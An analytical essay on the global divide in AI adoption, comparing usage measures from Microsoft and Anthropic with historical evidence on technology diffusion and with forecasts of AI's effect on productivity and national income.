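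The American result doesn't fit any simple version of Osborne's warning. He treated the United States as one of two AI powers and all other countries as at risk of falling behind, yet by this measure a larger share of people use AI in Spain, France and New Zealand. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* calls the country the world leader in AI innovation in the same sentence that gives its ranking. Owning the AI companies, having firms that use AI intensively and having many people who use it occasionally are evidently different advantages, and Microsoft measures only the last.

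The United Arab Emirates and Singapore rank first and second in AI use. RYT9 gives the Emirates 73.3 per cent in the second quarter, while IT之家 gives 70.1, which is the figure Microsoft published for the previous quarter and was probably carried over by mistake. The higher number fits better with *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026), which reported that the country was extending its lead over Singapore. Both governments have promoted AI, so the ranking is consistent with the idea that policy helps, but the countries' small size and wealth could also explain it.

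AI use rose quickly in some countries. South Korea gained 3.5 points in the second quarter to reach 40.6 per cent, the largest rise anywhere, and Saudi Arabia climbed from 30th place to 25th. Thailand rose from 12.4 to 13.4 per cent, a faster rate of growth than America's, but remains below the average for the South. Microsoft, which studied Japan as an example, thinks that better performance in Asian languages partly explains the acceleration in Asia during the first quarter. If that is right, better products can close some of the gap, and a government whose people speak a language that AI handles poorly may gain more by pressing for better models than by promoting the existing ones.

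The South also has roughly two-thirds of the people who use AI. This estimate is based on the share of working-age people who use it, which is 18.8 per cent worldwide, 28.8 per cent in the North and 16.2 per cent in the South. Those figures imply that about a fifth of working-age people live in the North. A company that wants to reach more people has good reason to go to Delhi, even though the average person there is less likely to use its product.

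These estimates are more reliable for some countries than for others. Microsoft sees activity on its own platforms and has to estimate the rest, so the figures must depend more on its adjustments in countries where few people own a computer and most go online by phone. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) repeats Microsoft's warning that coverage is limited in some countries, especially Russia, Iran and parts of China. The limited coverage of China is a serious problem because China is the other AI power in Osborne's account, and its population is so large that an error there could shift the average for the whole Global South.

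Counting users also gives the same weight to someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe in May and an engineer who directs agents all day. In OpenAI's September analysis of individual accounts, only 30.4 per cent of messages were related to work. OpenAI notes that this sample leaves out its business customers and Codex, so it understates use at work. Still, if much of what Microsoft counts is private use, a country could rise in the table without any firm or hospital changing how it operates.

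### How closely use follows income

Anthropic's usage index measures the volume of activity on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. It divides each country's share of that activity by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country that scores 1 uses Claude as much as its population would predict. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Singapore therefore used Claude 23 times as much per working-age person as Nigeria.

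These differences are much larger than Microsoft's ratio of 1.78. Microsoft averages over two large groups of countries, while Anthropic's extremes are single countries. Anthropic also counts how much people use the tool, and people in rich countries may be more likely to use AI and may also use it more heavily.

Anthropic found that, across countries, 1 per cent more income per head went with 0.7 per cent more use of Claude. Use therefore rises with income to the power of 0.7, so twice the income goes with about 1.6 times the use, and ten times the income with about five times the use. With a tenfold income gap, people in the poorer country use less Claude, but about twice as much for every dollar they earn.

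India's standing in AI use depends heavily on whether use is adjusted for population. *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that India came second to the United States in total use in Anthropic's January 2026 report, which drew on a million Claude.ai conversations from one week in November 2025. Osborne's hosts in Delhi could fairly call their country one of the world's largest users of AI, but India's use of Claude was only about a quarter of what would be expected for its population.

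The index is better than a count of users for judging whether the gap is growing, because it is based on each country's share of use. If use doubles everywhere, every country's score stays the same. In the January report, Anthropic's researchers saw "no evidence" that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use countries were pulling away. The nearly constant ratio in Microsoft's data adds some support to this finding, since the two companies observe different products and count different things.

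Another of Anthropic's comparisons suggests that the gap widened modestly. The top 20 countries' share of use rose from 45 to 48 per cent, so their use relative to the rest rose by about an eighth. That is a larger change than any in Microsoft's ratios, but much smaller than the tripling that OpenAI found between firms. Heavy users in rich countries may be increasing their use fastest, which counting users would miss. Or Anthropic may only have won customers in those countries during the period.

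Claude use is a limited measure of a country's AI use. Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks accounted for 24 per cent of the conversations it sampled, and most of those tasks involved programming. The index therefore partly reflects where programmers work. Within the United States, too, states with more people in computing and mathematical jobs use Claude more. The gap between states is narrowing, because use has been growing faster in those where it was low. But the states share a currency, a language and a mostly reliable power supply, so their convergence is weak evidence that countries as different as Norway and Nigeria will converge. It does show that an early lead in AI use can shrink quickly where conditions are similar.

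### Strauss's objection

Anthropic wrote in January that uneven AI use across the world remains "well-explained by GDP per capita". The Financial Times reported the findings under a headline about rich countries' greater use of AI deepening inequality. Ilan Strauss disagreed with both in *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026). Using the same data, he found that the link between GDP per capita and AI use largely vanishes among middle-income countries.

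Income and Claude use can be strongly linked across the whole world but barely linked among middle-income countries. Suppose every rich country scored about 3 on the index, every poor country scored about 0.2, and middle-income countries scored between 0.4 and 1.5 with no relation to their income. A line drawn through all the points would slope firmly upwards because the rich and poor countries' scores are so far apart, but it would be nearly useless for predicting which of two middle-income countries uses Claude more.

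Strauss's result matters to many of the governments that OpenAI wants as partners, because they belong to this middle group. Their countries' income does not determine how much their people use AI. Other factors must matter, perhaps the number of programmers, the quality of internet connections, how well the models handle the local language, or what employers allow, and a government can influence some of these. The result supports Osborne's remark about income better than his own company's token count does, since Anthropic's index is not limited to people who can afford one particular subscription.

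The finding gives less support to the more frightening part of his message. If AI use among middle-income countries has little to do with income, the countries in that group that use AI most are not noticeably richer than the others. This could be because AI has had too little time to affect incomes.

### Does use make countries richer, or do richer countries use more?

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all report where people use AI, but their figures don't measure how that use affects a country's income, which is what Osborne's warning is about. A correlation between income and AI use could arise because AI makes countries rich, because wealth makes AI easier to use, or because good schools and competent government increase both.

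Norway was much richer than Nigeria long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI cannot have caused that gap. The link between income and AI use in Anthropic's data must therefore come almost entirely from income itself or from whatever made some countries rich. Anthropic likewise explains the link by noting that the countries that use Claude most generally have reliable internet connections and economies built around office work rather than manufacturing.

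Microsoft also names electricity, internet connections and digital skills as the obstacles in the Global South. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak data, management and institutions. It advises developing countries to take low-cost AI tools built for specific tasks and adapt them to local languages and needs, which it expects to benefit them more than building frontier models. Where the power fails daily, a partnership with a chatbot company will not fix the cause of low AI use, and the money may do more good if spent on the electricity grid.

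Even if rich countries use more AI because they are rich, using it could make them richer in future, which would let them use still more. Incomes in the North and South would then diverge even if the ratio of users stayed at 1.78, because the North would benefit more every year. But if AI raises income very little, even a rapidly widening gap in use would do little harm.

A fair test would compare countries that had similar incomes, schools and power supplies in 2022 but then took up AI at different speeds, and would follow their incomes long enough to see a difference. Middle-income countries would be good candidates, since Strauss found that their AI use is only weakly related to income. There are less than four years of data so far, and much of the use in that time was people asking a chatbot questions.

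## Did countries that adopted earlier technologies late become poorer?

Countries that adopted earlier technologies late mostly became poorer than the leaders, but on average they still became much richer than they had been. OpenAI uses this history to argue for adopting AI quickly. Its January report compared AI with electricity and the internet and predicted that countries that seize the opportunity "will be ahead competitively, economically, and socially". It also cited steam engines and semiconductors as evidence that the biggest gains come from everyday use and not from invention alone. Electrification and the combustion engine brought a great divergence in living standards as well as growth, and Anthropic worries that AI could do the same if its effects prove largest in rich countries.

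### How late countries were, and what the delay cost

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Differences in when countries adopted technologies accounted for at least 25 per cent of the differences in income per head between them.

They inferred when each country launched its first steamship from how use grew afterwards, rather than looking up the date. They describe the method in detail in the paper's 2008 version. When a technology is new to a country, its use climbs steeply relative to the size of the economy, then more slowly over time. So a country whose curve is still bending sharply must have started recently. For steam and motor ships, the American curve was already fairly flat early in the data, which implied a start in 1813,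 25 years after the first American patent. The curves for Argentina, Japan and Nigeria implied 1868, 1901 and 1959.

The method fails fairly often. Comin and Hobijn kept only about two-thirds of their 1,278 estimates, and most of the rest implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. The estimates they kept still vary widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years.

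Comin and Hobijn used a standard model of economic growth to estimate how much delays reduce incomes. Total factor productivity in American business grew by 1.4 per cent a year after the Second World War. Higher productivity also attracts investment, which they accounted for by dividing that rate by labour's share of income, 0.7. Each extra year of delay therefore lowers a country's income by about 2 per cent. They then compared the income gaps that the delays implied with the actual gaps between the United States and 122 other countries. The implied gaps were about a quarter as large. They consider this a minimum, because data on old technologies are scarcest in poor countries, which were often the last to adopt them.

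The model's 25 per cent figure depends on the assumption that delay causes poverty, which the data cannot show. Something else could cause both, as with the link between income and AI use. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries rank in much the same order for one technology as for another. The order would probably vary more if each delay were a separate policy mistake, so a country that is late with nearly every technology probably has an underlying problem.

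### Poorer than whom?

Suppose best practice improves by 2 per cent a year and one country is always ten years behind in everything. When the leader's income is 100, the late country's is 82, which was the leader's income ten years earlier. Ten years later, the late country is at 100 and the leader is at 122. The late country is about 18 per cent poorer than the leader throughout, but its people are 22 per cent better off than they were ten years before.

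The gap stays at 18 per cent as long as the delay stays at ten years. A country falls further behind in percentage terms only if the delay grows or it gets less out of the technologies it adopts. The example also assumes that the country adopts every technology late. If a single technology accounts for a tenth of the yearly improvement, adopting only that one ten years late lowers income by about 2 per cent.

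Actual incomes followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Between 1820 and 2000, income per head rose 18.5-fold in Western countries (including Japan) and almost fivefold in the rest of the world. The average Western income was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) uses these figures, compiled by the economic historian Angus Maddison, to study the divergence. Osborne's word "poorer" is accurate only in relative terms, because average incomes rose in both groups.

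Averages can hide groups that became poorer. Indian hand spinners and weavers lost much of their market to machine-made British cloth in the nineteenth century. A country's income could also fall, at least for a time, if adopters elsewhere learn to provide its main goods or services far more cheaply. But India was under British rule and could not set its own tariffs, so its experience is poor evidence of how late adoption affects a country that governs itself.

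### Technologies arrived everywhere, but use did not even out

Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri extended the earlier work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and separated how late a country gets a technology from how much it then uses it. They adjusted for richer countries buying more of everything, so their measure of use does not simply reflect income.

The table gives their average adoption lag for seven of the technologies, and the average country's intensity of use as a share of the Western level.

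| Technology | Invention | Average lag in years | Intensity, Western level = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Adoption lags shrank everywhere, and fastest outside the West, but the gap in intensity of use between the West and other countries widened. Across all 25 technologies, intensity of use outside the West, relative to the West, was about 0.5 per cent lower for each year later that a technology was invented. The gap did not widen steadily, however. It is wider for cars than for computers or the internet, so the trend depends a good deal on how close the West and other countries came to using the oldest technologies equally.

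When Comin and Mestieri fed these trends into a growth model, the modelled income gap between the West and the rest grew by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000. The actual gap grew by a factor of 3.9, so the model reproduced about three-quarters of the divergence. In the nineteenth century, late arrival and low intensity each contributed about half. In the twentieth, late arrival mattered less, and low intensity drove the divergence. If intensity outside the West had stayed at its early level relative to the West, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

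This is the best historical support for OpenAI's emphasis on how much people do with AI once they have it, but much weaker support for measuring a country's progress by its number of users. A country could have had telephones in 1900 and still have fallen further behind over the next century because few of its firms used them.

Nobody knows exactly why intensity diverged. Comin and Mestieri found no link between how much capital a technology needs and when it was invented. Whether a technology's products can be traded did not explain the pattern either. Geography has not changed, and the quality of institutions has become more similar across countries, so neither is an obvious cause of a widening gap. Without a known cause, it is hard to say which policy would have prevented the divergence, and ministers should be wary of anyone who is sure that a particular programme will prevent another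 one.

Countries do catch up in their use of a single technology. Comin and colleagues found that differences in use narrowed by about 4 per cent a year, which would halve a gap in roughly 17 years. They also found that these differences narrowed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. This is compatible with the divergence, because a country can catch up in telephones while the leaders move on to computers.

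### Does it matter who invents the technology?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about national power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding thinks the decisive advantage comes from spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses in most industries, through the whole economy. Many other accounts hold that a country rises by dominating the most important new industry. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to the number of American engineers who could put machinery to use in many industries.

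If Ding is right, a country that builds no frontier models can still do well, which is encouraging for most of the governments Osborne addressed. Ding's argument also suggests how late adopters could become weaker, since it treats widespread use as a source of power in itself. But it favours training large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians, which takes years. Ding's cases are also rivalries between the largest economies, so a small country may not learn much from them about its own bargaining power.

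### The advantages of coming late

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made the classic argument that starting late can be an advantage. A latecomer can borrow methods that others paid to develop, and it can install the newest machinery straight away, while the pioneer is reluctant to scrap its old equipment. Gerschenkron thought this was why some backward countries industrialised in sudden spurts. He also thought they needed something to replace the conditions that had helped Britain. Germany relied on large banks to finance industry, and Russia relied on the state.

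Japan fits Osborne's account well. In 1870 its income per head was 42 per cent of the average for today's industrialised countries, and it had adopted steamships about as late as Latin America. Comin and Hobijn estimate that Japan adopted technologies invented in the twentieth century faster than the industrialised average, and by 1980 its income was 26 per cent above that average. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than countries in sub-Saharan Africa did. But they adopted newer ones about as fast as rich countries, and their incomes grew by around 6 per cent a year between 1960 and 1995.

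Osborne claimed in January that falling behind on AI will be difficult to reverse. These cases count against that claim, at least if he meant that even a determined government could not catch up. But all five economies took decades to catch up, and they did so by becoming fast adopters. Latin America, by contrast, adopted technologies invented before 1950 sooner than the average country but adopted later ones more slowly, and its position in the income rankings slipped.

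Sometimes a latecomer can skip a stage. Kenya's M-Pesa, which began in 2007, lets people store and send money by mobile phone through local agents. Millions of Kenyans could therefore make payments without needing bank accounts or new bank branches. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the United Nations agency for intellectual property (WIPO), cites M-Pesa as an African innovation that has benefited markets elsewhere.

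Kenya was late with banks and landlines but early with mobile money. It gained by adopting the new technology quickly, which is roughly what Osborne recommends. People often cite Kenya as a reason to relax about being late, but its experience supports skipping a particular generation of AI products better than it supports staying away from AI. A ministry that never bought chatbot subscriptions for its staff may lose little if it goes straight to something better in two years, provided that its staff can use it by then.

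Some evidence suggests that digital technologies have ended the long divergence in intensity of use. In 2026, the WIPO economists Fink, Menéndez and Raffo updated Comin and Mestieri's work with 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* They put developing economies' intensity of use at 110 per cent of the advanced level for 2G mobile networks, 98 per cent for 3G and 135 per cent for 4G.

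But those figures count everyone a network covers, including people who live within range of a 4G mast but have no phone. The method also judges use relative to income, so a poor country that covers nearly everyone will probably look more intensive than a rich country with the same coverage. For mobile phones, personal computers and the internet, Fink and colleagues still find intensity at half the level in advanced countries or less. Their results show that poor countries now get networks quickly, but are weak evidence that people there have caught up in using them.

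### Why the gains come late even for early adopters

The economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". Electric light bulbs were available by 1879. In 1900, according to David's figures in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving factory machinery. An observer at the time would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

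Factory buildings were much of the reason. According to History News Network, a single large steam engine drove a whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked several floors around it. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with one large motor but kept the belts and the building, which saved them fairly little. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A factory could then spread out on one floor, with the machines in the order the work required, and a fault in one machine no longer stopped the rest.

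That meant new buildings, new layouts and workers with different habits. According to Devine (1983), steam engines still made up around 80 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery at the turn of the century. Electric motors reached about 78 per cent only in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory (Devine, 1983). American manufacturing productivity accelerated markedly after the First World War, which *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes to the new kind of factory.

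Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson give a more general version of the argument in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology must invest in things official statistics mostly miss, such as retraining and redesigned procedures. Suppose a firm has 100 equally productive employees and five of them spend a year reorganising its work around AI. Its output falls by 5 per cent that year while its hours stay the same, so its measured productivity falls by 5 per cent, even though the five have built something valuable. Once the reorganisation takes effect, output rises without any visible investment to explain it. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

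A finance minister who compares an early adopter with a late one after two years could therefore reach the wrong conclusion, since the early adopter may look worse because it is investing more. But anyone defending the warning can also call a disappointing result the bottom of the J-curve. The J-curve is a serious defence only if its supporters say in advance roughly when results should start to improve and can point to the investments that will improve them.

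Electrification did not clearly favour early adopters. A manufacturer that bought a motor in 1890 but left its factory otherwise unchanged gained little over one that waited and built a good electric factory in 1915. But waiting helps only those who learn from early adopters in the meantime, and a firm can learn some things, such as which of its own procedures to change, only by trying the technology itself.

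### Where AI may be different

According to WIPO, the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, because it ran on networks and devices that people already had. The United States produced more than 70 per cent of global generative AI traffic at launch and around 25 per cent a month later, according to Fink and colleagues. But how well AI works still depends on the network, and in 2023 only 12 per cent of Africans had access to 5G, compared with 74 per cent of Europeans.

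If countries start using a new technology almost as soon as it appears, the 45-year average lag is a poor guide to AI. But the speed of ChatGPT's arrival is less reassuring than it looks, because countries already differ considerably in how intensively they use AI, and low intensity of use drove the divergence of the twentieth century.

AI may also do some of the work of adapting to AI. Factory owners had to find engineers to redesign their factories around electric motors, but an AI agent may be able to rewrite a hospital's old software, draft the training material and suggest a better way to schedule operations. The wait between adoption and gains could then be much shorter than forty years. Late adopters might benefit most, because the technology they buy would help them adapt to it. Or the firms that already use AI best might use it to reorganise even faster, and the gap would grow. The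 history of electricity and steam offers little guidance on which is more likely. Some of the old delays will persist, because AI cannot by itself repair a power line or settle a dispute over whose department loses its budget.

Faster progress would also widen the income gap caused by any given delay. If AI raised the pace of improvement from 2 to 4 per cent a year, a country ten years behind in everything would have an income 32 per cent below the leader's, instead of 18 per cent. But its income would also grow at 4 per cent a year, as long as it stayed no more than ten years behind.

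## How much has AI raised output so far, and what would waiting cost?

AI has probably raised output a little in the countries that use it most, but the gain is still too small to detect in national statistics. Forecasts of the gain over the next ten years range from under 1 per cent of output to about 20 per cent, so the cost of waiting could be trivial or very large.

### The standard calculation

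Many of these forecasts start by multiplying the estimated share of an economy's work that AI will affect by the estimated percentage saving on that work. Suppose writing reports accounts for $5 of every $100 of a country's costs, and AI makes reports 20 per cent cheaper. That saves $1 in every $100, so the country can produce about 1 per cent more with the same workers and machines. This is a gain in total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. The method relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It shows that, for small changes, the effect of a productivity gain in one task on total output is proportional to that task's share of the economy, however complicated the trade between industries.

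The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known calculation of this kind in his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He took an estimate that 19.9 per cent of tasks in the American economy were exposed to AI, and expected firms to find using AI profitable in about 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. He estimated that AI would save 27 per cent of labour costs in these tasks by averaging early studies of call-centre workers and people doing writing tasks. Labour makes up a little over half of a task's cost, so the total saving was 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over ten years. The gain in GDP would be closer to 1 per cent, according to MIT Sloan, which compared it with a forecast of 7 per cent for the world from the investment bank Goldman Sachs.

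If Acemoglu was right, Osborne's warning about income hardly matters. A country that kept AI out of every workplace for ten years would give up about as much income as it gains from eight months of growth at 1.5 per cent a year.

### How better models change the result

Both of Acemoglu's numbers describe an earlier generation of AI. The workers in those studies got suggestions from a chatbot, but many people now give agents such as Codex tasks that would take a person a working day or more.

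*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats the calculation with newer data from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It estimates a gain of 19.9 per cent over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's estimate. It projects that AI will raise a worker's productivity by 175 per cent, about six and a half times the 27 per cent that Acemoglu used. It also counts all exposed tasks, not just the 23 per cent that Acemoglu expected firms to find profitable, which multiplies the result by more than four.

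The 19.9 per cent is too high, however, if one applies the formula strictly. The formula needs a cost saving, and no task can become more than 100 per cent cheaper. Someone whose productivity rises by 175 per cent produces 2.75 times as much per hour, so the same work takes 36 per cent of the time, a saving of 64 per cent. With that figure the gain is about 7 per cent. (The difference hardly matters for small effects like Acemoglu's, and the formula is only approximate for large ones.)

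The table shows how the ten-year gain depends on the saving and on how widely firms use AI. It assumes labour makes up 57 per cent of costs, slightly more than Acemoglu's final figure implies, so the gain in his case is 0.7 per cent.

| Saving in labour costs | AI used in 4.6% of tasks | AI used in 19.9% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 27%, from the early studies | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 64%, from the newer projection | 1.7% | 7.2% |

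As AI models improve, a country loses more output if its firms make little use of them. With the early savings, a country whose firms used AI in few tasks would end the decade 2.4 points behind one whose firms used it in every exposed task. With the newer projection, the gap would be 5.5 points. That probably overstates the loss, because firms tend to start with the tasks where they save most. But the 19.9 per cent share comes from a list of tasks researchers drew up when models were much weaker, and AI can presumably help with a larger share today.

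*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) gives another reason for Acemoglu's low result. Most evidence of savings comes from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, and Acemoglu expected smaller savings from harder tasks, which depend more on context. The paper also reviews work by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti on bottlenecks. Suppose a building permit takes ten days, five for drafting documents and five for a site inspection. If AI makes the drafting instant, the permit still takes five days, and no further improvement in drafting will shorten that. For the same reason, if AI did a fifth of an economy's work at no cost and the rest still took as much labour as before, output could rise by at most a quarter.

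The formula also omits effects that could make the gain larger. Acemoglu's result holds only if AI works by making existing tasks cheaper or more productive, so it doesn't cover new drugs, new industries or faster research in general. These may turn out to be the most valuable effects of AI, but they are a weaker argument for adopting AI quickly, because a country can often benefit from a drug discovered abroad without using AI itself.

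### Forecasts for different countries

*The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, extended the analysis to the whole world. In its model, a country's gain depends on how much of its economy consists of industries that AI affects, how well prepared it is to use the technology, and whether it can get the necessary data and tools. The paper found that growth from AI in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries.

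Even a difference that large would change relative incomes only a little. If AI raised income by 5 per cent in a rich country and 2.4 per cent in a poor one, the ratio of their incomes would grow by about 2.5 per cent. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference, but Cerutti and colleagues doubt that they would remove it. Whatever agreements its government signs, a country with many farms and few banks has less work that today's AI can speed up.

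Cerutti and colleagues also expect AI to weaken a mechanism that has tended to spread gains between countries. When a rich country's exporters become more productive, its wages rise and services such as haircuts and nursing become more expensive there, which makes poorer countries cheaper by comparison. But AI has large effects on services sold domestically, so those prices may rise less.

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated the gains from AI in *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies* (Filippucci and colleagues, 2025). They expected AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years in the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology industries. The expected gains in several other G7 countries were up to 50 per cent smaller, partly because the economists assumed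 that firms there would adopt AI more slowly.

Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said on 4 December 2026 that broad adoption of AI could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the euro area over the next decade. Slower adoption would roughly halve that gain, according to EconoTimes' *ECB's Vujčić says AI could lift euro area productivity growth* (2026). The World Trade Organization was more optimistic, projecting that AI would raise world GDP by 12 to 13 per cent by 2040, though it would also widen the gap between countries if governments did nothing, as reported in Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy* (2025).

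These forecasts are easier to compare as yearly rates, although they cover different places and measure slightly different things.

| Forecast | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Total factor productivity, United States | 0.07 points |
| ECB staff, slower adoption, 2026 | Productivity, euro area | 0.15 to 0.2 points |
| ECB staff, broad adoption, 2026 | Productivity, euro area | 0.3 to 0.4 points |
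| OECD, 2025 | Output per worker or hour, most exposed G7 countries | 0.4 to 1.3 points |
| Goldman Sachs | World GDP | 0.7 points |
| World Trade Organization, 2025 | World GDP | 0.8 points |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | Output | 1.8 points |

All of the forecasts except Acemoglu's would matter to a finance minister, but none of them is independent evidence that adopting AI early brings larger gains. Economists at the OECD and the ECB assumed that the gain depends on how widely people and firms use AI, so their models had to show slow adopters gaining less. The models estimate the size of the loss if that assumption is right, but testing the assumption requires measurements.

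### What firms have noticed

In a survey of firms in four countries, 89 per cent said AI had had no effect on their productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 per cent said it had had no effect on employment, People Matters reported. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Four teams, including researchers from the Bank of England and the German central bank, ran the surveys between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Altiorem.

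This is less surprising given how little the executives used AI themselves. More than two-thirds used it regularly, but their use averaged only an hour and a half a week. If each of them did two hours' work in that time, they saved half an hour, or a little over 1 per cent of a 40-hour week. Few firms measure their productivity accurately enough to notice a change of that size, so executives who reported "no effect" in a survey may often have missed a small one.

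Yotzov and colleagues report that the same executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. The productivity gain works out at almost half a percentage point a year, a little above the ECB's forecast for broad adoption. About half of the gain would come from higher output and half from lower employment. Employees, however, expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

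A prediction by people who have so far seen no effect deserves some scepticism. But the survey mostly covers a period when people asked chatbots questions, and it ended before the use of agents grew rapidly in the first half of 2026. Although it is good evidence that countries lost little by being slow between 2023 and 2025, it is weak evidence about what they would lose by being slow from now on.

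### What national statistics show

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, above the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. ChatGPT did not exist for the first three of those seven years, so AI cannot explain all of the improvement.

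The figures are also revised by too much to reveal an effect of the expected size. The bureau first estimated third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, then raised that to 4.9 per cent a month later. It also raised growth over the whole year from 2.1 per cent to 2.4, a revision as large as the yearly gain the ECB's staff expect from AI in the euro area. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, writes that economists and policymakers expect the boom in AI spending to bring significant productivity gains in the future.

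*Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) reports that Britain's output per hour grew by 2.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and mentions the Financial Times' suggestion that AI may be part of the reason. Growth was higher, at 4.1 per cent, in the year to the third quarter of 2025, when people and firms used AI less. Services did grow faster than manufacturing and construction, as one would expect if AI were helping, but they often do so for other reasons.

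A change in how Britain measures productivity has affected the figures more than AI is likely to have done. The Office for National Statistics used to rely on a survey that asked people how many hours they had worked, and their answers increasingly overstated it. Taylor (2026) explains in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* that the office now combines several sources. Output per hour is 3.4 per cent higher than in 2019 by the old method and 8.8 per cent higher by the new one. Anyone who compares a new figure with an old one will see a productivity boom that is due only to the change of method.

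Comparing countries over a single quarter is no more informative. Britain and the United States grew fastest in the G7 in the third quarter, by 0.7 and 0.8 per cent, while France's economy shrank. Yet Microsoft estimates that a larger share of people use AI in France than in the United States.

Spending on AI can also raise GDP before the technology has made anyone more productive, because building a data centre counts as output. Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, said in October 2026 that AI investment was supporting activity in the euro area, where digital investment had reached an estimated 3.3 per cent of GDP, but that the effects on productivity remained uncertain (EconoTimes' *Lane Says AI Spending Supports Euro-Area Growth as Productivity Effects Remain Uncertain* (2026)). A country that hosts a large data centre may see its growth rate jump for a year or two, and its government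 could easily mistake the effect of construction for the benefits of AI.

A country can also keep up in average income while most of its people feel no richer, because higher productivity does not automatically reach workers. American output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent over the year, but hourly pay rose by only 0.7 per cent after inflation. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

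Economists are starting to replace guesses about what AI could do with records of how people use it. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper, uses five rounds of Anthropic's data to estimate how much labour cost AI saves and in which occupations. This improves one input to the standard calculation, but the result is still an estimate of what the savings should add up to.

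### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 is the nearest thing to a test of doing without AI. The country's data protection authority blocked the tool on 1 April over privacy concerns and lifted the ban late that month, after OpenAI responded. Italians lost access suddenly while their neighbours kept it, so researchers could compare the two groups before and after the block.

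In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, then recovered. Searches for tools that get around censorship rose at the same time, so many of the programmers had probably regained access to ChatGPT.

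Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users and gives a more complicated picture. Without ChatGPT, experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Perhaps beginners had been spending time on suggestions they could not yet judge. The models of early 2023 also made many more mistakes than today's.

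Jeremy Bertomeu and co-authors similarly used the ban to study financial analysts. They concluded that losing ChatGPT made it harder for analysts in Italy to process information about companies.

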